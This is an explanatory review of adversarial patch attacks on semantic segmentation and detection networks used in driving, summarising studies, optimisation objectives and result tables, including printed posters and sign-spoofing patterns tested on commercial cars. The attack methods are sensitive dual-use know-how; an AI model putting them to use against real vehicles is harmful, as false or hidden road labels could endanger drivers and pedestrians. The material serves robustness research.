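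Dilated convolution spreads out the positions that a filter reads. In one dimension, after three layers of filters that are each three positions wide, each output depends on 7 input positions. If the filters in the second layer read every second position and those in the third read every fourth, each output depends on 15 input positions, with no extra weights. DRN, a dilated residual network, uses this kind of convolution.

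PSPNet uses pyramid pooling, which divides the final feature map into grids at four scales, the coarsest being a single cell that covers the whole image, and averages the features in each cell. The network attaches these averages to the features at every position before it assigns labels, so each label depends slightly on every part of the image.

Attention instead computes how much each position should take from the features at every other position. PSANet connects each position in the feature map to all the others, and DANet adds to each position a weighted sum of the features at all positions. An attacker can exploit attention in a way that pooling does not allow, because a patch can increase the weight given to its own features.

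### Two masks and an objective

Nakka and Salzmann define the attack with two masks the size of the image. The perturbation mask M is 1 where the attacker may alter pixels, and the fooling mask F is 1 where the attacker wants to change labels. The attack is indirect if no pixel has a 1 in both masks, which they write as M ⊙ F = 0. A targeted attack looks for the perturbation δ that minimises

Σ J(target label, f(X + M ⊙ δ)), summed over the pixels where F = 1,

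plus Σ J(original label, f(X + M ⊙ δ)), summed over the pixels where F = 0.

Here X is the image, f is the network's output at a pixel, and J is the cross-entropy loss. The first sum pushes the chosen pixels towards their target labels. The second keeps all other labels as they were, including those of the altered region. For an untargeted attack, the first sum becomes the negative loss for the original labels.

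In the main experiments on Cityscapes, F covered moving objects such as cars, people and bicycles, and M was limited to static classes such as road and building. The target for each pixel of a moving object was the nearest static label, as in the earlier attacks that hid pedestrians. The researchers used 150 validation images, reduced to 1024 by 512 pixels, in which vehicles filled at least 8% of the picture. They left out images with only small vehicles because every pixel of a small object is close to the object's surroundings.

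At first, the attack could alter every static pixel by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 2.5 steps on the 0 to 255 scale. It gave the target label to 29% of the target pixels in FCN, a plain fully convolutional network, compared with 56% in DRN, 79% in DANet and 85% in both PSPNet and PSANet. The noise was faint, but it covered most of the image and could touch the edges of the cars.

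### Moving the noise away from its target

In the next test, the attack could not change the image within a set distance of any moving object. The table shows the share of target pixels that received the attacker's label. The attack stopped once it had fooled 90% of them, so 90% is effectively the maximum. The U-Net figures come from the supplement to the 2019 version. U-Net compresses the image and then expands it. Nakka and Salzmann had to train their own copy, which was not very accurate.

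| Network | mIoU without attack | No minimum distance | At least 50 pixels | At least 100 pixels | At least 150 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | 66% | 64% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| DRN | 64% | 86% | 22% | 3% | 1% |
| DANet | 67% | 90% | 81% | 43% | 10% |
| PSPNet | 73% | 90% | 73% | 60% | 23% |
| PSANet | 72% | 90% | 71% | 65% | 47% |
| U-Net | 33.7% | 89% | 70% | 60% | 47% |

A gap of 50 pixels, about a twentieth of the image's width, protected FCN almost completely. Its receptive field probably extends further than that, since even the older network built on VGG16 had a field 404 pixels wide. But a receptive field includes every pixel that could influence a label, and those near its edge can have too little effect for an attacker to exploit.

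These attacks made large changes to the image. Pixel values could change by up to half their full range, and the largest changes averaged between 0.25 and 0.49 of that range, or roughly 64 to 125 on a scale of 0 to 255. A version that limited the L2 norm instead used less than a third as much total change against PSANet at 100 pixels and still fooled 66% of the target pixels.

The attacker also has less area to alter at greater distances. For FCN, the L2 norm of the noise fell by about half between 50 and 150 pixels, while the largest change stayed at 0.38, which suggests that the altered area shrank to about a quarter of its size. Part of the decline along each row is therefore probably due to the smaller area rather than to distance itself. The networks can still be compared with each other because they all faced the same restriction.

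### Searching for the most sensitive places

An attacker with room for only a few stickers needs to know where to put them. Nakka and Salzmann split the static part of each Cityscapes image into blocks of 60 by 120 pixels and added a penalty to the objective:

λ₂ · Σ ‖δ in block t‖₂ + λ₁ · ‖δ‖₂² + the attack loss.

The first term adds up the lengths of the perturbations in the separate blocks, which favours putting the noise in a few of them. Suppose one perturbation has a length of 5 in a single block, and another has lengths of 3 and 4 in two blocks. The squared lengths add up to 25 in both cases, so the second term is the same, but the first term is 5 for the single block and 7 for the pair. This penalty, known as group sparsity, tends to reduce the noise to zero in blocks that contribute little to the attack.

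The researchers then kept the blocks with the largest perturbations and optimised the noise again without the group penalty. When the attack could alter 25% of the static pixels, it fooled 78% of the target pixels in PSANet, 70% in PSPNet, 64% in DANet, 23% in DRN and 12% in FCN. When it could alter only 5%, it fooled 44% in PSANet, 21% in both PSPNet and DANet, 4.5% in DRN and 1% in FCN. On Pascal VOC, where the attack altered the background to erase the objects, a 5% limit still let it fool 69% of the target pixels in PSANet and 12% in FCN.

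Nakka and Salzmann needed full access to the network to search for the noise and its position. Both were specific to each image, and the blocks chosen for the noise could lie right next to a car. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for their inference that a small sticker could make moving objects disappear from a network's output.

### One patch for every image

Nakka and Salzmann's universal patch comes closer to a sticker. They computed a single pattern, fixed at the centre of the image, from 100 Cityscapes images and tested it on the other 400. The pattern is still noise added to the picture, with a limit of 0.3, or about 77 steps, so some of the scene shows through. Any wrong label counts as a success. The fooling mask covers the whole image, including the patch itself, so the attack is not strictly indirect, as they acknowledge.

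The table shows the share of all labels in the image that changed.

| Network | Patch covers 1% of the image | 2.3% | 4% | 9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | 2% | 4% | 9% | 18% |
| DRN | 3% | 8% | 14% | 28% |
| DANet | 4% | 10% | 15% | 42% |
| PSPNet | 3% | 11% | 27% | 83% |
| PSANet | 37% | 60% | 70% | 90% |
| U-Net | 26% | 58% | 76% | 90% |

A patch covering 2.3% of the image changed 60% of PSANet's labels but only 11% of PSPNet's, about the same share as DANet's. Even the 11% includes labels outside the patch, which can itself account for at most 2.3 percentage points. Changing 83% of PSPNet's labels took a patch covering 9% of the image. The paper concludes that an attacker can fool both PSANet and PSPNet by altering as little as 2.3% of the image, but this describes PSANet better than PSPNet.

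The example images for FCN show damage only around the patch. Brown and colleagues had predicted roughly this for segmentation networks in general, but the prediction fails for PSANet on street scenes. On Pascal VOC, small patches hurt PSANet about as much as FCN. A patch covering 2.3% of the image changed 8% of PSANet's labels and 7% of FCN's. Larger patches hurt PSANet more, and one covering 4% of the image changed 28% of its labels and 10% of FCN's. Small patches may work better against PSANet on the street scenes in Cityscapes because those images resemble each other much more than Pascal VOC photographs do, which would make it easier to find one small pattern that works on all of them.

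### Accuracy or context?

Nakka and Salzmann conclude that more accurate segmentation networks are more sensitive to indirect local attacks because they use more context. Their data support the role of context much better than the role of accuracy. Without an attack, FCN, DRN and DANet have nearly the same mIoU, between 64% and 67%. But with a gap of 50 pixels, the attack fooled 2% of target pixels in FCN, 22% in DRN and 81% in DANet.

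U-Net fits the claim about accuracy even less. It was by far the least accurate of the six networks, but it was as vulnerable as PSANet at a distance of 150 pixels and almost as vulnerable to the universal patch. This result is limited evidence, though, because a poorly trained network may be easy to fool for reasons unrelated to context.

The best evidence for the researchers' conclusion comes from FCN, PSPNet and PSANet, which all use the same backbone, ResNet-50. PSPNet and PSANet, which add a context module, are 6 to 7 points more accurate than FCN and far easier to attack from a distance. The module probably causes both differences. If so, an engineer who improved accuracy in another way, such as with better training data, would have no reason to expect more vulnerability to distant patches.

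Networks with the same range can differ in how vulnerable they are to a distant patch. DANet and PSANet both connect every position to every other, but at 150 pixels the attack fooled 10% of the target pixels in DANet and 47% in PSANet. The weight a network gives to distant positions when it assigns a label presumably matters too.

### Choosing what appears, and where

The attacks described so far either erased objects or caused arbitrary errors. Mirsky designed visible patches that make a chosen class appear at a chosen place away from the patch, for example pavement in the middle of a road. The objective is similar to that of Nakka and Salzmann, but it includes only the labels in the target region. Mirsky averaged this objective over random images, patch positions and sizes, as in EOT, and counted an attack as successful if at least 80% of the target region received the chosen label.

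The attack succeeded up to 93% of the time on average for the four classes that worked best. On new street images from CamVid, the patch for trees succeeded 98% of the time and the patch for buildings 25%.

Mirsky attributes this to the context that networks learn from their training images. For example, a row of buildings on one side of a street suggests another opposite, and a patch can imitate such clues. A patch could easily make a network label almost any area below the horizon as road, but could not easily make it label the top centre of the picture, where buildings rarely appear, as a building. On a blank image, a patch could not create distant objects. The labels an attacker can choose therefore depend on the rest of the scene.

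Mirsky's comparison of architectures only partly agrees with the ranking from Cityscapes. PSPNet was the least susceptible of the four architectures tested. The most susceptible were FPN and Unet++, a successor to U-Net, neither of which uses attention. Mirsky suggests that the connections which carry features of different scales through these networks also carry the patch's influence. The two studies used different datasets and attacks, and Mirsky allowed only three minutes of optimisation per image, so their results do not necessarily contradict each other. Both found the U-Net family vulnerable, but an architecture that resists one kind of distant attack may still be vulnerable to another.

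### Transformers that attend to the whole image

Many newer segmentation networks are transformers, which move information around the image mainly through attention. Lovisotto and colleagues had already reduced the mean average precision of the detector DETR to less than 3% with a patch covering 0.5% of the input. *Towards Robust Semantic Segmentation against Patch-based Attack via Attention Refinement* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examined whether attention also makes segmentation networks vulnerable.

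They first estimated each network's effective receptive field, the area of the image that affects a label in practice. To do this, they computed the gradient of the output at the central pixel with respect to every input pixel and averaged it over 1,000 images. The field was fairly small for ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, and covered almost the whole image for ViT, a standard vision transformer. Swin, which limits attention to local windows, was in between.

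They then used DAG to compute a patch of 150 by 150 pixels for the corner of each image. The target map kept the outlines in the scene but replaced every class with one that was not there. The table shows the mIoU between the network's output and the target map on ADE20K, which has 150 classes. A higher mIoU means a more vulnerable network.

| Network or backbone | Attention | Match with the attacker's map |
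|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | None | 5.9% |
| FCN | None | 7.0% |
| PoolFormer | None | 9.6% |
| Swin, in two different networks | Local | 20.8% and 29.3% |
| Nonlocal | Global | 40.4% |
| ViT | Global | 74.6% |
| DeiT | Global | 79.2% |

Attention explains the results better than the general distinction between transformers and convolutional networks, and the PoolFormer and Nonlocal rows are the clearest evidence. PoolFormer is built like a transformer but uses pooling instead of attention, and it resisted the patch almost as well as the convolutional networks did. Nonlocal adds global attention to an ordinary convolutional backbone, and the patch controlled much more of its output.

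Yuan and colleagues also tested this explanation by modifying SegFormer, a transformer designed for segmentation, so that no token could receive more than 30% of another token's attention. The match with the attacker's map fell from 49.3% to 34.1%, while mIoU on unaltered images barely changed (from 48.3% to 48.1%). Because limiting attention reduced the damage, attention must be part of how the patch's effect spreads. Much of the damage probably remains because the cap applies to each token separately, so a patch that covers many tokens can still receive most of the attention.

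On Cityscapes, a corner patch gave the attacker nearly full control of SegFormer's output. The output matched the attacker's target map at 87.1% mIoU when the target had swapped classes and at 90.9% when it had arbitrary stripes. In an untargeted test with a 100-by-100-pixel patch, SegFormer's mIoU fell from 78.6% to 23.6%, and a Swin-based network's fell from 78.9% to 35.6%. The two networks were almost equally accurate before the attack, so here too accuracy does not explain why one lost more than the other.

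Limiting attention to part of the image does not protect a network against every attack. Yuan and colleagues cite earlier work in which local attention made classifiers less robust to noise across the whole image. Global attention can help a classifier find evidence that survives such noise elsewhere in the image. Mask2Former, a segmentation transformer, restricts attention to the regions where it predicts an object. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) reports that Mask2Former seemed slightly more robust than other networks under 20 steps of whole-image PGD. But after 40 steps with a budget of 2, its mIoU on ADE20K was 0.35%, compared with 3.8% for SegFormer.

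Yuan and colleagues computed a new patch for each image. In *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, Shekhar, Devkota and colleagues (2025) instead trained one universal patch for each of seven networks. Each patch covered 1.9% of the image, at its centre. On new Cityscapes images, SegFormer's mIoU was 81.2% with a random patch and 44.9% with its adversarial patch. In the example images, SegFormer labelled large areas of sky and vegetation far from the patch as "building". The other six networks are convolutional. Their errors were mostly close to the patch, and five of them lost between 3.5 and 13 points. The sixth, BiSeNetV2, fell from 68.4% to 29.9%, a larger drop than SegFormer's, so a convolutional design does not guarantee robustness to a small patch. Shekhar and colleagues do not explain this drop.

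These patches hardly affected networks they weren't trained on, lowering their mIoU by less than a quarter of a point more than a random patch did. *OmniPatch* (Aggarwal, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) improved on this by training a single patch on SegFormer and a small convolutional network together and placing it where SegFormer was least certain of its labels. This patch was the same size as the earlier ones and lowered the mIoU of four networks not used in training by 7 to 15 points.

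SegFormer lost only about 7 points, although it was one of the two networks used to train the patch. In the example images, the errors were centred on the patch in every network. The researchers had to shrink SegFormer's input to save computing resources, so the result is hard to compare with the 36-point loss that Shekhar and colleagues measured. A patch that must fool a convolutional network as well may be unable to take full advantage of SegFormer's attention. In that case, an attacker who does not know which network a robot uses would have to accept a patch with much less effect on distant labels.

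## Tests of patches in simulation and on real streets

A pattern is physically realisable if an attacker can make it as a real object and it still fools the model when a camera records it. Printers cannot reproduce every colour. Sun and shade change the pattern's brightness and contrast, distance shrinks it, and an oblique angle distorts it. The camera adds noise and blur, and the perception software may crop or resize the picture before the network receives it. On a moving vehicle, these conditions change from frame to frame, so the pattern has to work for long enough to affect what the vehicle does. Researchers pasted the segmentation patches that changed distant labels into image files, so those patches were not tested under any of these conditions.

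### The stop-sign dispute of 2017

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, argued that a moving car is hard to fool because its camera captures each sign from many distances. They altered photographs of stop signs, printed them on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, equivalent to viewing a full-size sign from a few metres away. At 0.5 metres, the detector YOLO found 65% of the unaltered prints but only 29% of those altered with an iterative attack. At 1.5 metres, it found 28% of the unaltered prints and 27% of the altered ones, so the attack had almost no effect. But YOLO already missed most of the unaltered prints at that distance, so there were few detections for the attack to prevent.

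Distance does not always weaken an attack. At 0.5 metres, a traffic-sign classifier's recognition rate was 67% for unaltered prints and 47% for prints with FGSM perturbations made to fool it. At 1.5 metres, the rates were 30% and 7%. Lu and colleagues think these perturbations worked better from further away because they were coarser. They wrote that adversarial examples might turn out to be "a curiosity with little practical impact" if nobody could make a pattern that works under most viewing conditions.

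Athalye (2017) replied about a week later in *Robust adversarial inputs*. He conceded that ordinary adversarial images are fragile, and showed one of a cat that regained its correct label when enlarged by 0.2%. He then optimised an image over many random rescalings, and it fooled the classifier at every scale he targeted. Adding random rotations, shifts and noise to the optimisation made the image robust to those too. This method, an early form of expectation over transformation (EOT), answered the question for classifiers.

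Detectors were harder to fool than classifiers. The stop-sign stickers of Eykholt and colleagues had misled a classifier given cropped pictures of signs, but the detector Faster R-CNN still found the same signs reliably. In December, three of the four sceptics published a successful attack of their own in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017). They made three patterns, each covering a whole stop sign. When they inserted the patterns digitally into video, Faster R-CNN found the sign in 1 of 110, 10 of 110 and 1 of 40 frames.

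They then stuck printed versions onto a real sign and drove past. The detector found the two less altered signs in 65% and 43% of frames, about as often as an ordinary stop sign nearby (58% and 48%). It found the most heavily altered one in 37% of frames, compared with 74% for the ordinary sign. The ordinary sign was harder to detect because it was 20 inches wide, not 30, so the comparison probably understates the attacks' effect. Patterns confined to a small part of the sign rarely worked, even digitally.

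### Training a patch for the street

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2022), Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues asked whether printed patches can fool segmentation networks on the road. They chose ICNet, BiSeNet and DDRNet, which are fast enough to run in a car. All three process the image along parallel paths, some for context and some for fine detail, and then merge the results. BiSeNet also uses attention. They also included PSPNet, which is too slow for real-time use, for comparison.

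They wanted the patch to cause as many errors as possible outside its own area. Cross-entropy is poorly suited to this because pixels that are already wrong dominate its gradient. The researchers therefore computed one gradient for the pixels that were still correct and another for those that were already wrong, and combined them:

γ · g_correct / ‖g_correct‖ + (1 − γ) · g_wrong / ‖g_wrong‖.

Dividing each gradient by its length makes the two groups' gradients the same size, and γ then sets how much each counts. In the version that worked best, γ is the share of pixels outside the patch that are still classified correctly. If 90% are correct, changing them gets a weight of 0.9 and reinforcing the existing errors gets 0.1. As the errors spread, the weight shifts to the misclassified pixels. When Nesti and colleagues trained an EOT patch on ICNet, the split loss converged after about 25 passes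 through the training images, while plain cross-entropy was still improving slowly after 200.

The researchers also considered two penalties meant to help a patch survive printing and photography. The non-printability score multiplies together the distances between a pixel's colour and each colour the printer can produce, so it is zero if the printer can match the colour exactly. The smoothness penalty adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels to discourage fine noise, which printers and cameras blur. According to the paper's supplementary material, they left the non-printability score out of their experiments because it was not strictly necessary, but they found the smoothness penalty crucial.

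They compared two ways of placing the patch during training. The EOT version changed its size by up to 20% and shifted it randomly around the centre of the image. The scene-specific version used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator that gives the exact position and orientation of the camera and each billboard. From these, they calculated where the billboard's corners would appear in each image and warped the patch to fit. Training therefore used only views a passing car could have, but the attacker needs an accurate 3D model of the street.

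### From photographs to a simulator

Nesti and colleagues first tested their patches on Cityscapes photographs. They trained each patch on 250 images and pasted it into the 500 validation images, with a patch of random pixels as a control. The table gives the mIoU for their smallest and largest patches.

| Network (mIoU with no patch) | Share of image covered | Random patch | Trained with EOT | Trained without EOT |
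|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICNet (78%) | 2.1% | 70% | 58% | 54% |
| ICNet | 8.6% | 60% | 38% | 28% |
| BiSeNet (69%) | 2.1% | 63% | 45% | 39% |
| BiSeNet | 8.6% | 54% | 19% | 5% |
| DDRNet (78%) | 2.1% | 73% | 65% | 55% |
| DDRNet | 8.6% | 65% | 45% | 9% |
| PSPNet (79%) | 2.1% | 76% | 42% | 33% |
| PSPNet | 8.6% | 67% | 1% | 0% |

The largest EOT patch lowered ICNet's score by 40 points, but a random patch of the same size lowered it by 18, partly because the network cannot label what the patch covers. PSPNet lost far more to the adversarial patches than the three real-time networks did, probably in part because it pools over the whole image.

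The patches trained without EOT were the strongest on every network. They always appeared at the same size in the centre of the image, so the optimiser could adapt them to those conditions.

For the second stage, the researchers put billboards at three places in a CARLA town and applied the patches to them like posters, so the simulator rendered them with the rest of the scene. Each patch was 7.5 metres wide and 3.75 metres high. The researchers had retrained the three real-time networks on simulated images. The table shows the mIoU on 100 test images per scene.

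| Network and scene | Random patch | Trained without EOT | Trained with EOT | Scene-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICNet, scene 1 | 51% | 51% | 49% | 48% |
| ICNet, scene 2 | 64% | 64% | 61% | 61% |
| ICNet, scene 3 | 63% | 63% | 59% | 59% |
| BiSeNet, scene 1 | 44% | 42% | 36% | 31% |
| BiSeNet, scene 2 | 60% | 60% | 58% | 58% |
| BiSeNet, scene 3 | 47% | 46% | 46% | 45% |
| DDRNet, scene 1 | 51% | 50% | 46% | 46% |
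| DDRNet, scene 2 | 62% | 62% | 52% | 49% |
| DDRNet, scene 3 | 65% | 65% | 58% | 59% |

The patches trained without EOT, which had been the most effective on Cityscapes, now had almost the same effect as random ones. On average, EOT patches lowered the score by 4.7 points more than random patches did, and scene-specific patches lowered it by 5.7 points more. By mIoU, the scene-specific method was better than EOT in four of the nine cases, equal in four and worse in one, although Nesti and colleagues write that it outperformed EOT in almost every case.

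The simulator only approximates a real street. Its images lack photographic realism and camera noise, and the researchers set every scene at noon under cloudy skies. The baseline scores are also lower, partly because some classes cover only a few pixels in these scenes and can score zero. Comparisons between kinds of patch are more reliable than the absolute figures because the researchers tested every patch under the same conditions.

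### A poster beside the road

For the third stage, the researchers collected 1,000 images by driving around their city with a dashboard camera. They used the images to train an EOT patch on ICNet, printed it as a one-by-two-metre poster, and set it up outdoors. They had no correct labels for these streets, so this stage has no mIoU figures. In the example images, the adversarial poster changed the labels of a significant area around it, while a random poster did not. Parts of the image far from the poster kept their labels.

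The effect grew as the car approached. In *On the Real-World Adversarial Robustness of Real-Time Semantic Segmentation Models*, Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues (2022) measured it by covering the poster with white pixels in each frame and calculating the share of labels elsewhere that changed. This share was below 15% in the early frames.

Geometry explains part of this. If the camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an object's width in pixels is 1,000 times its real width divided by its distance. At 20 metres, a poster two metres wide and one metre high covers 100 by 50 pixels, or 0.24% of a 2048 by 1024 image. It would have to be less than 7 metres away to cover 2.1%, the share covered by the smallest Cityscapes patch. The billboard in the simulator would cover about 3.4% at 20 metres if it faced the camera, so small size alone may not explain why patches were weak in the simulator.

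Nesti and colleagues conclude that their results cast doubt on the practical relevance of such attacks on segmentation. In their supplementary material, however, they describe the attacks as a possible threat and note that, to save money, they used a poster smaller than the billboards advertisers may legally put up.

The doubt is justified for the real-time networks they tested. The attacker had full access to ICNet and training images from the same city, yet the poster's effect stayed local. But one poster, one network and one location are a small sample, and the researchers did not try the scene-specific method outdoors. They also did not test PSPNet in the simulator or on the street, although it was by far the most vulnerable network on Cityscapes. A local error can still be dangerous if it falls on the road ahead. In the simulator, parts of the pavement disappeared from ICNet's output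 when the car was close to the billboard.

### Two patches, and patches with a purpose

A street usually has more than one surface for a poster. Rossolini and colleagues split the patch into two smaller ones with about the same total area and placed them in the left and right halves of Cityscapes images. They excluded the pixels under the patches from the score, so their figures are not directly comparable with those above. At the largest size, ICNet's mIoU was 75% with one random patch and 43% with one adversarial patch. With two patches, it was 68% when they were random and 21% when they were adversarial. Two patches were also more effective than one against DDRNet, but they were less effective against BiSeNet at every size after accounting for the effect of random patches.

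In CARLA, the researchers used two full-size billboards, which doubled the total area. They report a large improvement, but much of it disappears when the attack is compared with two random patches. Against that control, the second billboard helped only the scene-specific patches, which the attacker had fitted to the street. The average loss beyond the control rose from 5.7 to 7.2 points for these patches and fell from 4.7 to 1.0 for EOT patches.

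The same researchers tried to make pedestrians disappear by training a pair of universal patches to give pedestrian pixels the label of the nearest other class. The patches lowered pedestrian IoU from 76% to 73% on ICNet, from 85% to 70% on BiSeNet and from 89% to 88% on DDRNet. Metzen and colleagues' universal noise had hidden 92% of pedestrian pixels on an older network, but it covered the whole frame, including the pedestrians.

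Turning the road into pavement was much easier on two of the networks. The road's IoU fell from 98% to 12% on DDRNet and to 37% on BiSeNet, but only to 94% on ICNet. The road occupies roughly the same place in every Cityscapes image, which probably makes it an easier target for a universal patch than pedestrians are. These were digital tests, so they give an upper estimate of what printed patches might do.

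### Patches on unfamiliar networks

Each of these patches was tested on the network it was trained on. Nesti and colleagues also tried medium-sized EOT patches on the other networks. On Cityscapes, these transferred patches lowered mIoU by 2 to 9 points more than random patches did, compared with 12 to 50 points more for patches used on the network they were trained on. In CARLA, transferred patches lowered mIoU by at most about one point more than random patches did.

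Shekhar and colleagues found even less transfer in 2025, including between sizes of the same network. A patch trained on the large version of PIDNet lowered that version's mIoU from 90.0% to 79.1%, but the medium version scored 86.1% with the same patch and 86.2% with a random one. Their patches covered half as much of the image as those in the earlier transfer test, which may explain part of the difference.

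Their results provide little evidence about printed patches. They describe the method as a form of EOT, but they rescaled, cropped and flipped only the street image, then pasted the unchanged patch at its centre. The patch never had to work at another size or angle, or in different light.

The later OmniPatch did transfer to unseen networks, but also only in digital tests. A stronger attack or a more vulnerable architecture could therefore prove the pessimism about transfer wrong, though neither has yet done so for segmentation on a real street.

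### Realistic patches on 14,651 signs

Street tests are too expensive to repeat thousands of times. In *REAP*, Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues tried to combine scale with realism by digitally adding patches to photographs of 14,651 real road signs. They adjusted each patch to match the sign's brightness, contrast and angle to the camera. To check the method, they photographed 44 real signs with and without a printed patch and compared the photographs with their digital versions.

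REAP tests detectors, not segmentation networks. The attacker has full access to the detector and makes one patch for each type of sign. An attack succeeds if the detector finds the sign without the patch but misses or misclassifies it with the patch. The table compares success rates on REAP with those on a common kind of synthetic test, in which researchers paste a drawing of a sign onto random backgrounds. The small patch is 10 by 10 inches, and the large one is two rectangles, each 10 by 20 inches.

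| Detector | Small patch, synthetic | Small patch, REAP | Large patch, synthetic | Large patch, REAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 73.1% | 39.2% | 99.6% | 82.0% |
| YOLOF | 88.6% | 38.9% | 100% | 86.1% |
| DINO | 56.9% | 28.0% | 96.4% | 83.5% |

Hingun and colleagues conclude that patches are less of a threat than people had believed. That holds for the small patch, but the large one succeeded more than 80% of the time against every undefended detector. The large patch is obvious to anyone looking at the sign, though earlier researchers had used patches of about that size on stop signs. Some successes may also come from covering part of the sign, which the success rate does not separate from the adversarial effect.

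The synthetic test did not even predict which types of sign were easiest to attack. Lighting accounted for much of the gap. Leaving out the lighting adjustment raised the attack's success rate by 23 percentage points on YOLOF and 14 on Faster R-CNN. Randomly varying the colours while training the patch, the usual EOT remedy, did not make it more effective.

### Road tests on cars and driving systems

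*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) tested a printed patch on a pedestrian filmed from a car travelling at about 7 kilometres per hour. The detector found the person with a confidence above 0.9 when they held a blank sheet of paper, but missed them completely when they wore the A4 patch on their chest, so the paper covering part of the body does not explain the miss. However, the test was a single slow drive filmed with a phone camera, and no driving system acted on the detector's output.

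Attacks have been much less effective on commercial cars. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested published sign-hiding attacks on four car models from leading brands. The researchers made the patterns on public recognition models, since manufacturers do not disclose their own. Of 30 combinations of attack, source model, sign and car, 28 had no effect, and the other two hid the sign from one car's recognition function every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. Poor copies of the attacks are unlikely to explain the gap, because the researchers had first reproduced success rates close to or above the published ones on academic models.

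One likely reason for the failures is that these cars, once they have recognised a sign, keep it in memory until they have passed it. An attacker who wants to hide a sign must therefore succeed every time the car could detect it. If an attack has a 90% chance of hiding the sign at each of ten independent moments, its chance of succeeding at all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. An attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that is not there needs only one success. Even if each attempt has only a 10% chance of working, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. When Wang and colleagues recalculated published results to include this memory, some hiding attacks with success rates of roughly 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less, even with full access to the model.

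*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an easier attack than hiding a real sign. The researchers used an image generator to make patterns that look like logos or graffiti to people but that a recognition system classifies as a particular traffic sign. In physical tests under varied distances, angles and lighting, the patterns succeeded 83.3% of the time on average, and they succeeded 97% of the time against the sign-recognition systems of two leading car brands. This result refutes any general claim that commercial systems resist printed attacks, though it does not contradict the earlier failures to hide signs. The researchers tested the effect on driving only in simulation, where the false signs caused an unnecessary emergency stop every time.

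Some newer driving systems use end-to-end planners, which go directly from camera images to a planned path without recognising signs or labelling pixels as a separate step. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested universal patches on such planners using recorded drives from the NAVSIM benchmark. One planner, GTRS-Dense, lost at most 3.3% of its driving score to patches but deteriorated substantially under digital attacks. The researchers attribute the difference to the constraints on a universal patch rather than to general robustness in the planner. On one recorded drive examined in detail, patches mainly caused frontal collisions and never made the planner leave the road or enter the wrong lane.

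*Beyond Crash* (2026) reports a closed-loop test, in which the network's decisions move the vehicle and so determine what its camera sees next. The researchers varied brightness, contrast, size and blur while training the patches, then showed a sequence of them on a phone screen to a physical test vehicle programmed to go straight. The vehicle went left, straight or right according to the patch on display, and it completed the attacker's whole sequence in both test environments. Unlike a printed poster, a screen lets the attacker change the pattern as the vehicle moves.

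## Measuring the robustness of segmentation networks

A network's robustness at a given perturbation budget is its score under the worst perturbation within that budget. Nobody can try every perturbation, so researchers run an attack and report the resulting score. This score is only an upper bound on robustness, because a better attack might do more damage. If an attack lowers a network's mIoU from 76% to 40%, the true worst case is 40% or lower. A high score under attack can therefore mean that the network is robust or that the attack is weak. Likewise, if a printed poster barely affects a network on the street, a better poster might still affect it more.

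Formal verification can prove that no perturbation of a given size will change a network's output. But Arnab and colleagues noted in 2017 that the methods of the time could not handle large segmentation networks.

### Eight architectures and four attacks

Arnab and colleagues ran the first broad comparison of segmentation networks under attack. They tested eight architectures: FCN8s, SegNet, E-Net, ICNet, Dilated-Net, CRF-RNN, PSPNet and DeepLab v2. The test images were 346 photographs from Pascal VOC and the 500 Cityscapes validation images, reduced to 1024 by 512 pixels.

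All four attacks belonged to the FGSM family. One was FGSM itself, and another took a single step towards the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability at each pixel. The other two were iterated versions of these, which changed each pixel value by one step per iteration and ran for only ten iterations with a budget of 8.

Because the networks differed in accuracy on clean images, the researchers compared them by IoU ratio, the score on attacked images divided by the score on clean ones. If one network falls from 80% to 40% and another from 60% to 36%, their ratios are 50% and 60%. The second network has the better ratio, although the first is more accurate under attack. The networks ranked in mostly the same order by IoU ratio as by absolute score under attack. SegNet was an exception, and had the lowest absolute score under FGSM with a budget of 8.

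Networks with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, were more robust. FCN8s and DeepLab v2 were both more robust when built on the residual network ResNet-101 than on VGG16. PSPNet was the most accurate network on Pascal VOC, but DeepLab v2 was more robust, keeping a higher IoU at every budget.

Arnab and colleagues found that E-Net and Dilated-Net were about equally robust on Cityscapes, although E-Net's parameters take up 1.5 MB and Dilated-Net's 512.6 MB. Dilated-Net did better only against single-step attacks with budgets of 4 or more. This matters for robots with little computing power, because earlier work on classifiers had suggested that small networks are the most vulnerable. Removing Dilated-Net's context module made it slightly more robust and less accurate, which fits the later finding that context lets distant patches do damage.

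The iterated attacks seem to have been too weak. At large budgets on Cityscapes, plain FGSM did more damage than the iterated attack towards the least likely class. With a budget of 32, FGSM left PSPNet with an IoU ratio of 2.5% on Cityscapes, compared with 27.9% on Pascal VOC. Arnab and colleagues suspect that something about the Cityscapes training data makes networks vulnerable to single-step attacks. But the iterated attack could have reached any perturbation that FGSM found, so its smaller effect means either that its search failed or that aiming for the least likely class was a poor way to cause errors.

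### Noise made at the wrong scale

DeepLab v2 processes each image at 50%, 75% and 100% of its size and keeps the most confident prediction for each pixel. This multiscale version was the most robust network in the comparison. To find out why, Arnab and colleagues generated adversarial noise at one scale and tested it at another, with a perturbation budget of 8. The table gives the IoU ratio of the network that sees only the full-size image. Its iterated attack targets the least likely class.

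| Scale at which the noise was made | FGSM | Iterated attack |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 93.6% | 100% |
| 75% | 57.9% | 79.0% |
| 100% | 37.7% | 15.5% |
| All three together | 37.2% | 16.8% |

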